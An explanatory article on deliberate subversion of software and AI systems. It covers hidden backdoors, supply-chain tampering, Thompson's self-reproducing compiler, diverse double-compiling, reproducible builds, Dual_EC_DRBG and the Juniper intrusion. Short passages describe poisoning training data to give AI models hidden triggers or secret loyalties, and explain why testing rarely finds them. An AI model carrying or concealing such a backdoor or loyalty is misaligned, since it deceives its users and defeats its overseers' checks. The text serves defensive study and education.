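# Deliberate subversion of software and AI systems, and the defences against it

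## What subversion is and how it differs from ordinary failure

Subversion, in computer security, is the secret and deliberate alteration of a system so that it serves the attacker while appearing to work as intended. The system may be a program, an encryption standard, a piece of hardware or an AI model. The attacker may be an employee, a criminal group or an intelligence service, and may act at any time between the first design and the latest update. An early definition, from P. A. Myers's 1980 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, is the "covert and methodical undermining of internal and external controls over a system lifetime" (quoted by Emory Anderson, Irvine and Schell in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*). Myers was thinking of unauthorised access to information, but the same method can also change what a system does, for example by making an AI model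 favour one company's products.

Suppose a firm buys a payroll program to which a programmer at the supplier has added a hidden account. The account's user name does not appear in the list of users, but entering it gives full rights to change where the wages go. The program pays 400 people correctly every month for six years, so the firm has no reason to complain. The hidden account is a backdoor, a hidden function that gives its maker access or control and that normal use does not reveal. The secret user name is its trigger, the input or condition that activates a backdoor.

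The same program could go wrong without any subversion. A programmer might make a mistake in rounding hours that underpays people who join mid-month. This is a bug. Nobody intended it, and the first employee to check a payslip carefully will find it. Or the server might fail on payday, which is an outage, and everyone will know within the hour. Engineers measure a system's reliability, meaning how consistently it delivers its service, by its outages and errors. Bugs and outages both lower reliability, but the hidden account does not.

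A break-in is closer to subversion. An outsider may discover that the login page mishandles very long names and use that to get in. Myers called this penetration. It depends on a flaw that the attacker did not make and that the supplier may soon repair. A subverter needs access to the system at some point in its life, which is harder to get, but can then plant a suitable flaw in a place nobody else knows. That flaw may survive many new versions. Emory Anderson and colleagues therefore regard subversion as the natural choice of a patient and well-funded attacker. One person may plant the backdoor and another may use it years later, which makes the attack easy to deny. An intruder can also break in and keep a foothold without using it to cause harm. This is called dormant access, and service goes on as usual while it lasts.

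A backdoor differs from a bug in its intent, which the code does not record. A careful attacker will make a backdoor look like a mistake. Emory Anderson and colleagues remark that some security failures of their day could as easily have been subversion as error. Much strange code, however, is just badly written. Investigators therefore usually have to rely on other evidence, such as who made the change and who gained from it.

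### From author to user

Programmers write source code, text that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a compiled program, a long series of numbers that a processor can execute but people can read only with great effort. Most programs also contain dependencies, components that somebody else wrote. The payroll program may use one to produce payslips and another to compress files. Developers download such components from a package registry, a public store such as npm or PyPI. Each component has at least one maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes to it and release new versions. The build system is the set of computers and scripts that turn source code into the program that users install. The supplier later sends updates, new versions that often install themselves. A product's supply chain is all the people, tools, components and data involved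 in making and delivering it.

The firm can check an update's digital signature to tell whether it came from the supplier. The supplier keeps one key private and publishes a matching one. Only someone with the private key can compute a valid signature for a file. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A valid signature is evidence that someone with the private key signed the file, not that the file is harmless. The key also may not belong to the person named as its owner. In January 2001 VeriSign, a company that vouches for the owners of keys, issued certificates in Microsoft's name to people who falsely claimed to work there.

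Developers train an AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They collect data, mostly internet text for a language model, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts that data well. The first, very large training run is called pretraining. Smaller later runs, called fine-tuning, shape the model's behaviour, for instance so that it answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. People cannot simply read the weights, just as they cannot simply read a compiled program, but the weights have no source code for a reviewer to turn to. The nearest equivalent is the training data, which is far too large to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of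 words) for one large model.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Data poisoning can produce one, and an insider with access to the training run would have other ways to do so.

The table below is arranged by the stages a product goes through on its way to the user. The software cases come from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, and the AI column draws on Vassilev and colleagues.

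| Point on the way | In software | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, added code that redirected money to the contractor | Strangers plant text on websites from which developers collect training data |
| Storage | An intruder put two malicious changes into the stored source code of PHP, a programming language | Attackers buy web addresses on a published data list and replace the pages |
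| Dependencies | An attacker released a version of the component event-stream with code absent from its public source | A company builds on another developer's model, and a backdoor survives the company's own fine-tuning |
| Build or training | Intruders alter the build system, so that clean source code yields a malicious program | Someone with control of the training run or the weights changes the model directly |
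| Publication | With leaked credentials, an attacker uploaded a malicious file to the place where Codecov's users download its software | Someone offers a tampered model for others to download |

An attacker needs to compromise only one of these points, and each dependency has the same points of its own. The table excludes some attacks on AI systems because they do not change the model. For example, a web page may contain instructions that a chatbot reads and follows. This manipulates a working system and resembles a break-in more than subversion.

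### Why an adversary differs from chance

Testers find accidental faults roughly in proportion to how often those faults occur. Suppose a fault appears on a fraction *p* of payslips and a tester checks *n* payslips at random. The probability of missing the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) for small *p*. If the fault affects one payslip in a thousand, a tester who checks 5,000 of them has a 0.7% chance of missing it. Testing works tolerably well because the faults it misses are mostly rare ones, which affect few people.

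The hidden account's trigger is one user name among more possibilities than anybody could try. A random test has practically no chance of finding it, but the attacker can open the account whenever they want.

The classic treatment of this difference is *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), which examines cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are. Anderson and Needham assume that an opponent controls the network and can alter messages, so the designer is in effect programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast this with Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by accident. Schneier (2001), in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, draws the same line between reliable software, which has to withstand random errors, and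 secure software, which has to withstand someone who repeatedly tries to make it fail.

Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working while its central computers were busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but did not tie the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. Millions of ordinary withdrawals would never have exposed the mistake, because honest customers do not rewrite their cards. Anderson and Needham also report that experts took twelve years to notice an error in one published protocol and seventeen years to notice one in another, which Needham had co-written, though each protocol was only a few messages long.

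These flaws were honest mistakes, so an attack on them is a break-in. The argument applies more strongly to subversion. Someone who breaks in can choose when to attack and what input to use, but has to rely on a flaw that already exists. A subverter also chooses the flaw, and can study the supplier's tests before doing so.

Emory Anderson and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to show how far testing falls short. A tester receives a sealed device that adds two 72-bit numbers and must establish that it adds correctly for every input. There are 2⁷² × 2⁷², or 2¹⁴⁴, pairs of numbers, so at a billion tests a second the work would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. If a saboteur has made the device wrong for a single pair, the tester will not find it. Finding an unknown backdoor in a real system is harder still, because the searcher does not know where to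 enter guesses and might not notice a successful one.

But an engineer who can open the device in the experiment and see that it is a chain of 72 one-bit adders can test each adder completely in a moment and then check the connections. Emory Anderson and colleagues conclude that the security-critical core of a system should be so small and clearly structured that reviewers can trace every line of it to a stated purpose. They think nothing else works, and call security tests "worthless" for showing that a system is free of backdoors. They are right when the trigger is well made and the tester sees only the outside, but the claim seems too strong as a general rule. Attackers make mistakes, and a hidden function uses time, memory or network traffic that somebody may notice.

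Writing a backdoor can take less skill than one might expect. For his master's thesis, *A Demonstration of the Subversion Threat* (2002), Emory Anderson added eleven lines of source code, spread over several places, to the core of the Linux operating system on a file server. A single malformed network message switched the backdoor on, which let a chosen user read and change other people's files, and another message switched it off. Anderson had legitimate access to the copy he altered and made no serious attempt to hide the changes. The thesis is therefore evidence of how much effort it takes to write a backdoor, but it shows little about how hard it is to get one into a product.

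### Five kinds of defence

The most direct defence is to limit who can make changes. Suppliers check the backgrounds of staff, lock down development computers, and require a second person to approve each change. According to SLSA, a two-person review could have caught the SushiSwap contractor. Under the same rule, the payroll supplier's programmer would have needed an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. The weakness is that the supplier has to be right about everyone with access for the life of the product. Emory Anderson and colleagues note that some people with security clearances have turned out to be spies.

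Another defence is to check that a file came from the right place by the right route. Signatures do part of this, and a provenance attestation adds a signed record of which build system made the file and from which source code. The firm could then refuse any payroll update that did not come from the supplier's own build system and source. The publisher of a dataset can similarly publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each item, so that a developer who downloads the item later can check whether it has changed. But SLSA does not cover producers who set out to make malicious software, and its rating of a product does not take into account the ratings of the product's dependencies. In the payroll case, the attestation would be accurate but would not expose the hidden account, which is in the supplier's own source code.

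Inspecting the product means reading the source code, testing the program, filtering the training data or searching a model's weights for signs of a backdoor. It is the only one of the five that could find the hidden account before anyone uses it, but it is also where the attacker's freedom to choose matters most. Emory Anderson and colleagues recall demonstrations in the early 1970s in which a manufacturer could not find backdoors in its own system even after learning that they were there and how they worked. Methods for inspecting AI models are still new. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary scanning can deal with some risks from third-party models, but that backdoors in the weights need new approaches.

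A different approach is to compare independent copies of a program. A reproducible build gives exactly the same file whoever runs it, so several parties can build the program from source and compare results. As OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains, any copy that deviates is then suspect. To achieve this, the developers of the programming language Go had to remove ten sources of variation, including file paths that ended up inside the program. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Andrew Ayer has independently verified more than 2,672 builds of Go's compiler and related tools, and every one matched. The method catches tampering that happens between the source and the finished program, but it doesn't catch malicious source code, because every honest rebuilder will reproduce it exactly.

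The remaining defence is to assume that the others have failed, and to limit and repair the damage. The firm might have its bank hold any payment to a new account until a second person confirms it by telephone, and keep records and backups that the payroll program cannot alter. These measures work even if nobody knows about the hidden account. Vassilev and colleagues likewise recommend that developers treat AI models as untrusted components and place them where a bad output can do little harm. Such precautions inconvenience everyone every day, whether or not there is an attacker.

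Banks, hospitals and power grids depend on software with long supply chains, and they work well nearly all the time. People often infer from this that the operators must already be managing the risk of subversion. There is disagreement about whether good service is evidence of that, or only evidence that the operators handle accidents well.

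## A compiler that hides its own backdoor: Ken Thompson's 1984 example

A compiler turns a line of source code such as `pay = hours * rate` into perhaps four instructions for the processor: fetch the hours, fetch the rate, multiply, and store the result. The compiled program is called an executable. A compiler is itself a program that must be compiled, and its developers usually write it in the language it translates. Something else has to compile the first version, such as a translator written in another language. After that, developers compile each new version's source code with the previous version's executable. A compiler in use today may therefore descend from decades of earlier versions, and its executable can contain behaviour inherited from them that does not appear in its current source code.

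Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, used his lecture for the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, to show how an attacker could exploit this. He gave the lecture in October 1983 and published it in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

### The three stages of the lecture

Thompson begins with a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. This looks impossible, because a program that contained its whole text as a quotation would also have to contain the quotation of the quotation, and so on without end. The trick is to store the text once and use it twice. An English sentence can do the same:

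Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following the instruction produces the same line again. Thompson points out that another program can easily write a self-reproducing program, and that such a program can carry any amount of extra text, which it copies along with the rest.

He then shows how a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. C programmers write `\n` in text to mean a new line, and the compiler replaces it with the right number. The compiler's own source code in effect defines `\n` as `\n`, which works because the older compiler that translates it already contains the number. Suppose the developers want `\v` to mean a vertical tab, which has the number 11. The old compiler rejects any source code that uses `\v`, so they write 11 in the source, compile it, and install the result.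 Then they replace the 11 with `\v`. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler will contain it. Thompson calls this as close to a "learning" program as he has seen.

In the last stage he uses the same method to plant a backdoor. He adds a few lines to the compiler so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, the resulting program also accepts a password of his choosing. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would notice those lines, so he makes a second addition that takes effect when the compiler compiles a compiler. It uses the self-reproducing technique to insert both additions into the new executable. He compiles this source once, installs the executable and deletes the additions from the source. From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source code of the compiler gets a compiler with the backdoor, which adds Thompson's password to the login program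 even when that program's source code is clean.

An auditor could thus read every line of both programs, find nothing wrong, compile them personally and still install the backdoor. Examining the executables may not reveal it either, because, as lecture notes from NYU point out, an attacker may also have altered the disassembler, the program that turns the numbers in an executable back into readable instructions. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs for the attack.

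### The program Thompson really wrote

Thompson had carried out the attack about eight years before the lecture. Russ Cox, then the lead developer of the Go programming language, asked him for the code in 2023, and Thompson replied that nobody had asked before. Cox published it with a commentary in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023). The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and the file dates put it in June 1975. Another copy had gone unnoticed among old tapes that Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Thompson, gave to an archive in 1997.

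Cox ran the code on a simulated Unix system of the period. The clean compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918. He installed the altered compiler, recompiled the compiler and the login program from clean source code, and logged in as the administrator with the secret password. The added code simply compares each line of the input with a few distinctive lines from the login program and the compiler, and inserts text where it finds a match. A programmer who reworded one of those lines would have disabled part of the attack without knowing it.

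Thompson induced another group of Unix developers, known as PWB, to copy the compiler. They noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself, because a mistake by Thompson added one unnecessary byte per round. They experimented until the self-reproduction broke, which left them with a clean compiler. The accounts that Cox collected differ in details but agree that the backdoored compiler did not spread beyond the group. One member has described this as discovering the backdoor. Thompson wrote in 2021 that he was not sure they ever understood what was going on, according to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Either way, the growth that alerted them came from a bug that a more careful attacker would have tested for.

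Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force security review of Multics, an earlier operating system, by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Schell also co-wrote *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*. Attackers have since tampered with other developers' tools. The NYU notes mention Induc, a worm found in 2009 that attacked the Delphi compiler to inject code into the applications it compiled. In 2015 developers used a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools that put malicious code into over 4,000 iPhone apps. That attack did not need a self-reproducing compiler. Cox remarks that few attackers would bother with Thompson's method when easier ones exist, which is probably true of most attackers, though less so of one who wants to stay in place for years.

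### Diverse double-compiling

Anyone with a clean copy of the 1975 compiler could have exposed the altered one by comparing the file sizes, which differ by 2,194 bytes. But the PWB group had no obvious way to make a clean copy except with the suspect compiler. The programmer Henry Spencer suggested a way round this in a few sentences, and the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed it in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

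Suppose a firm has the source code of a C compiler, `compiler.c`, and an executable, `suspect`, that supposedly came from it. The firm also obtains `other`, the executable of an unrelated C compiler. It then does the following:

1. Compile `compiler.c` with `other`, and call the result `stage1`.
2. Compile `compiler.c` again, this time with `stage1`, and call the result `stage2`.
3. Compare `stage2` with `suspect`, bit by bit.

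`stage1` will not match `suspect`, because two different compilers normally choose different instructions for the same source code, and it may be bigger and slower. But if `other` has translated correctly, `stage1` behaves as `compiler.c` specifies, so it gives the same output as any other faithful translation of `compiler.c` for the same input. `stage2` is therefore the file that an honest supplier would have produced. If `suspect` contains Thompson's additions, it will differ from `stage2`. In the case Cox ran, `stage2` should be 10,724 bytes and `suspect` 12,918.

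In symbols, let *c*(*s*, *x*) be the file that results when compiler *x* compiles source code *s*. The test is then whether

*c*(`compiler.c`, *c*(`compiler.c`, `other`)) = `suspect`.

This form assumes that the supplier compiled `compiler.c` with a compiler made from the same source code. If the supplier used an older version, the firm has to compile that version's source code in step 1. Wheeler's 2005 paper on the method covered only compilers that compile themselves, and his dissertation removed that restriction.

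The method also requires the compiler under test to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. If it writes the time of day into its output, for example, it will fail the test even if it has no backdoor. Cox ran into a small case of this when two of his files differed in six bytes, only because the compiler had recorded the name of the source file. `other` only has to compile `compiler.c` correctly, and doesn't have to be deterministic, fast or suitable for everyday use.

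The assumption that matters most for security is that `other` does not share the trap. Wheeler notes that `other` could even be malicious, as long as nothing in it affects this test. The same applies to the operating system and other programs used in the test. An attacker could pass the test by subverting `suspect` and `other` in the same way, but the firm can choose `other` after the attack, use several, or write its own. Wheeler proved formally that the method works if its assumptions hold, and he checked the proof with a separate program. He also tried the method on four compilers, including one he had deliberately corrupted and GCC, a large and widely used C compiler.

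A match proves that the source code accurately represents the executable, but not that the source code is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly added usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. The test would not normally flag such a feature if it were in the compiler's source code, but reviewers can look for it there, and programmers read source code every day. A mismatch is weaker evidence, since a timestamp can cause one.

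Thompson was right that reading source code cannot show that a program is free of backdoors, but his moral goes too far. As Wheeler argues, everybody has to trust other people's work. In 1984 programmers had no practical way to check that work. They have one now, but few have used it. Apart from his own, Wheeler knows of only one public use on a real compiler, the small C compiler GNU Mes. Its developers compiled it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC, and later with another compiler, and got identical files each time. Wheeler thinks this raises confidence only to a limited extent, because the three systems had so much in common.

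### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling needs reproducible builds, and so does any other check of an executable against its source code, such as checking whether intruders have altered a release. The Reproducible Builds project has worked on making builds reproducible since about 2014. Timestamps are the most common obstacle.

Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux with tens of thousands of packages, has gone furthest in measuring its progress. Levsen's *reproduce.debian.net* (2026) describes a service that recreates the recorded build environment of each package Debian has published, rebuilds the package and compares the results. In a separate stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions, Reproducible Builds found that 95.4% of packages in forky, the coming Debian release, built identically on ordinary PC processors.

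The table compares Debian with other collections. The figures for the other collections come from studies that the project summarises in its monthly reports for February, June and July (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

| Collection | Share of rebuilds identical to the original | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debian forky, PC processors, May 2026 | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian trixie, the current release, PC processors, May 2026 | 95.6% | Levsen |
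| Security updates to trixie, PC processors, May 2026 | 82.7% (15 source packages failed) | Levsen |
| Nix, another package collection for Linux, 2024 | Up to 93% | Reproducible Builds, June |
| F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps | 94% of the app versions that could still be rebuilt, which were 83% of those tested | Reproducible Builds, July |
| Popular releases on PyPI, the registry for the language Python | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool | Reproducible Builds, July |
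| Docker images (ready-to-run software bundles) from GitHub projects | 2.7% at first, about 21% after changes to the build settings | Reproducible Builds, February |

The PyPI and Docker figures matter because many companies get their software from such places rather than from Debian. A low figure is not a sign of tampering. The PyPI study also used a looser comparison that ignores harmless differences, which matched 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source code. But as long as most packages fail the strict test for innocent reasons, a package that fails it because of tampering will not stand out.

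In May 2026 Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" (Gevers, 2026). Debian's software now stops packages from moving towards the next release if they are new and nobody can reproduce them, or if they have stopped being reproducible. BornHack's talk announcement, *reproduce.debian.net*, dates that release to 2027. Gevers said in a follow-up that developers can ask for exceptions, and packages that already failed can stay for now.

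Such checks protect users only if somebody acts on the results. The June report describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer asks two independent rebuilders about every package and refuses to install any they have not confirmed. Levsen, who helps run Debian's rebuilding service, has asked others to set up their own so that users don't have to put all their trust in him.

Reproducible builds alone do not defeat Thompson's attack. Debian's service deliberately uses the same compiler that Debian used. If that compiler inserted a backdoor, every rebuilder would get the same backdoor and report a match.

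### Starting from 357 bytes

Another defence against Thompson's attack is bootstrapping, which replaces the unreadable early compilers so that the whole chain starts from something a person can check. Go's developers do part of this. Anyone can start with Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C, use it to compile Go 1.5, use that to compile Go 1.6, and so on up to the present version. No Go compiler has to compile itself, but the first step still needs a C compiler.

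Janneke (2023) reported in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that Guix, another version of Linux, built more than 22,000 packages from a single 357-byte program called hex0. The program reads a text file of two-digit codes and comments, and writes one byte for each code. Its own source code is such a file, so a reader can check the program against its source by eye, byte by byte. The Guix manual therefore counts the 357 bytes as source code.

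From there each program builds a slightly more capable one, up to M2-Planet, which can compile GNU Mes. Mes compiles a small C compiler called TinyCC, which leads to a very old version of GCC and then to newer ones. The chain goes through old versions because GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it since 2013. In his 2026 master's thesis, Laurent Huberdeau proposes a different starting point. His C compiler, pnut, can build itself from readable files with any standard Unix shell, the program that carries out typed commands. He argues that this suits diverse double-compiling.

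Guix has not removed every unreadable file. In 2023 the first steps still ran under a driver program of about 25 megabytes, some 70,000 times the size of hex0, and the method worked only on PC processors. The builds also need an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to run on.

The processor itself is even harder to check. Thompson wrote that a backdoor in microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could in principle extend to hardware, but showing that two chips are equal is much harder than showing that two files are. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor with a backdoor that a single employee at a chip factory could have planted.

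## A backdoor in an encryption standard: Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper

Thompson's backdoor was in a compiled file that nobody read, but a backdoor can also be put in a published document, as long as the key to it is a number that the document leaves out. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual EC), a method of producing random numbers that NIST made a US standard in June 2006.

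### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a laptop connects to a bank's website, the two computers agree on a secret key and encrypt their messages with it. To agree on the key, each computer generates a large random number. An eavesdropper who can predict either number can work out the key, however good the encryption is. The computers also send some random numbers openly, including a nonce, a number used only once, which distinguishes one connection from every other.

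A computer has little true randomness, so it uses a pseudorandom number generator to stretch a small amount into as much as it needs. The generator keeps a secret number, called its internal state, from which it computes each output and then the next state. The calculation is always the same, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that the same generator often supplies both public nonces and secret keys, so it must be impossible to work back from an output to the state.

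### The generator's two steps

Dual EC calculates with points on an elliptic curve, the set of solutions (*x*, *y*) to a certain kind of equation. Adding two points by a fixed rule gives a third point on the curve, and adding *s* copies of a point *P* gives *sP*. A computer can do this quickly even if *s* has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*. Finding *s* is called the discrete logarithm problem, and much everyday encryption depends on its difficulty.

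The standard specifies a curve, for example one called P-256, and two points on it, *P* and *Q*. From a state *s*, the generator does the following:

1. It computes the point *sQ* and outputs its *x*-coordinate without the first 16 bits.
2. It computes the point *sP* and takes its *x*-coordinate as the next state.

An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of *sQ*, but cannot get *s* from it. The weakness lies in how *P* and *Q* are related. Any point on this curve is some multiple of any other, so there is a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The standard does not give *d*, and nobody can calculate it from the two points. But someone who chooses *d* first and then computes a *Q* to match will know it. That person can multiply the point behind an output by *d*:

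*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the next state. For example, if *d* is 3 and *s* is 5, the output comes from 5*Q*. Multiplying that by 3 gives 15*Q*, which is the same as 5*P*, so the attacker can find the next state without learning *s*.

The attacker can easily try every value of the 16 missing bits, since there are only 2¹⁶, or 65,536. For each one, the attacker completes the *x*-coordinate, solves the curve's equation for *y*, multiplies the point by *d* and checks whether the resulting state predicts what the victim's computer sends next.

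Bernstein and colleagues describe a test of the attack on real software for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The *d* for the official points is not public, so the testers replaced the points with their own. With 16 processors, the attack took at most about two seconds against one version of BSAFE, a software library from the company RSA Security, and about an hour against another. It took up to three hours against Microsoft's library. Much of the difference came from how many random bytes each product sent unencrypted.

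### From draft to withdrawal

Dual EC came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also helps protect American ones. Bernstein and colleagues trace it to 2003, when the US delegation asked ISO, the international standards body, to replace its draft on random numbers with an American text that included Dual EC and the same *P* and *Q*. ISO adopted it in 2005.

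In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop that summer, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key gives *d* directly. He added that *Q* could be generated in another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered. Two Certicom employees had discovered the attack by January 2005. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it that year to ANSI, the American standards body.

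NIST published the standard even though outside researchers had shown in spring 2006 that the generator's outputs were measurably biased. Two of them pointed out that outputting far fewer bits at each step would stop their attack. This would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker cannot guess a hundred missing bits. In March 2007 NIST revised the standard so that the generator updated its state once more after each request. In the 2006 version, fresh input from the user had often blocked the backdoor, and the extra update made it work again. The official reason for the update was to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have protected them better without helping an attacker.

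The public learned of the problem in August 2007 from a short conference talk by Shumow and Ferguson, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They objected that the standard did not explain how *Q* was derived. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) told readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and kept Dual EC in the standard.

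On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times* and other newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately weakened an encryption standard. That month NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using Dual EC. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. NIST removed Dual EC from the draft standard in April 2014 (Nextgov, *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, 2014) and published the final version without it in June 2015.

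### What is known about intent

Kelsey has said publicly that the NSA designed Dual EC, and Johnson's email shows that the agency blocked discussion of a safer way to make *Q*. By Kelsey's account, the NSA told ANSI that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". The standard let users generate their own points, but a product that did so could not get the government's security certificate. As of December 2013, NIST knew of nobody who had generated points in a verifiably random way, according to its slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*.

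The claim that the NSA kept *d* and meant to use it is an inference. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness, but did not name Dual EC. Nobody has published *d* or shown that the NSA used it.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for itself, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and left others free to use their own points. This innocent explanation does not account for the instruction to Johnson, or for why the agency would pay a company to make Dual EC the default for its customers. Ron Rivest, a co-founder of RSA who reviewed the history for NIST, called it a "smoking gun" and a backdoor "almost certain", according to Menn's *Experts report potential software "back doors" in U.S. standards*. The evidence on design seems to support his reading.

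### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which guard the edge of an organisation's network and run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links between, say, a head office and its branches. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, with its own *Q* in place of the NSA's. It has never explained how it generated that point. What is known about later events comes mainly from *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) and a later, shorter version, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues reconstructed those events by reverse-engineering dozens of ScreenOS releases.

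As a safeguard, Juniper had planned to use Dual EC only to supply starting values for a second generator, and to let only the second generator's output leave the device. But the second generator never ran. Its loop was supposed to repeat until a counter reached 32, but the routine that prepared the starting values had already set the same counter to 32, so the device sent out raw Dual EC output. The same release lengthened the nonces in VPN connections from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes from one point, so the old nonces would have been too short. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made these changes.

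In 2012 somebody with access to Juniper's source code replaced *Q* with a different point and changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test so that the test still passed. Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's *Q* from September 2012 until December 2015. Juniper's customers included telecommunications companies and US military agencies, according to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021). To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a *Q* of their own and decrypted recorded VPN traffic. A strong shared password would have protected some configurations.

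Users saw nothing wrong because the new *Q* worked as well as the old one. The generator's output looked just as random to anyone who did not know the matching *d*, both ends of a connection still computed the same key, and messages arrived intact. The eavesdropper only had to listen, which leaves no trace on the device. No test of the output could have exposed the change, and three years of normal service were no evidence that *Q* had not been replaced. Someone who compared the *Q* in the product with the one Juniper had originally chosen would have seen the difference immediately. Reproducible builds would not have helped, because the intruder had altered the source code.

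Juniper also had reason to check its code in October 2013, when it responded to the Snowden reports with an article assuring customers that they were safe because ScreenOS used Juniper's own point and a second generator. By then the intruder had replaced that point, and the second generator had been idle for five years. A laboratory had certified the product without noticing this. Juniper found the change in an internal code review and announced it on 17 December 2015, together with a hidden administrator password that somebody had added by April 2013.

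### A backdoor that changes hands

The NSA's term for a weakness that only it can exploit is NOBUS, "nobody but us". Dual EC fits the description in theory, because an outsider cannot calculate *d* from the two points. But an outsider who can alter the software can replace *Q* with a point for which they know *d*, which also shuts out whoever knew the old *d*. At Juniper this took a change to a few constants. Adding the same kind of access to a product without Dual EC would have required much larger changes, which a reviewer would have been more likely to notice.

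The Juniper case bears on a long argument about whether companies should build in a way for the police to read encrypted messages. Critics had mostly worried that someone would steal the key, but Juniper's intruder replaced *Q* instead. Nobody outside Juniper knows whether anyone held the *d* for its first *Q*, so it is not certain that the intruder took over a working backdoor, but the intruder needed only the mechanism. CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* reports that US lawmakers later asked the NSA about its part in the affair.

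### Constants that anyone can check

The designers of Dual EC could have made *Q* safe by using the cryptographic hash of a published phrase as its *x*-coordinate. Anyone could repeat the calculation. A *d* would still exist, but nobody would know it, and trying many phrases would not help the designer find one.

The method gives less assurance when it is used to choose the curve. The NSA also supplied the seeds, or starting numbers, for P-256 and the other NIST curves published in 2000. A hash of each seed determines part of the curve's equation, so the agency could not pick a curve directly. But if it had known of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a billion, it could have tried about a billion seeds and published one that produced a weak curve. The agency did not say where the seeds came from, and in 2014 Rivest advised moving away from the curves.

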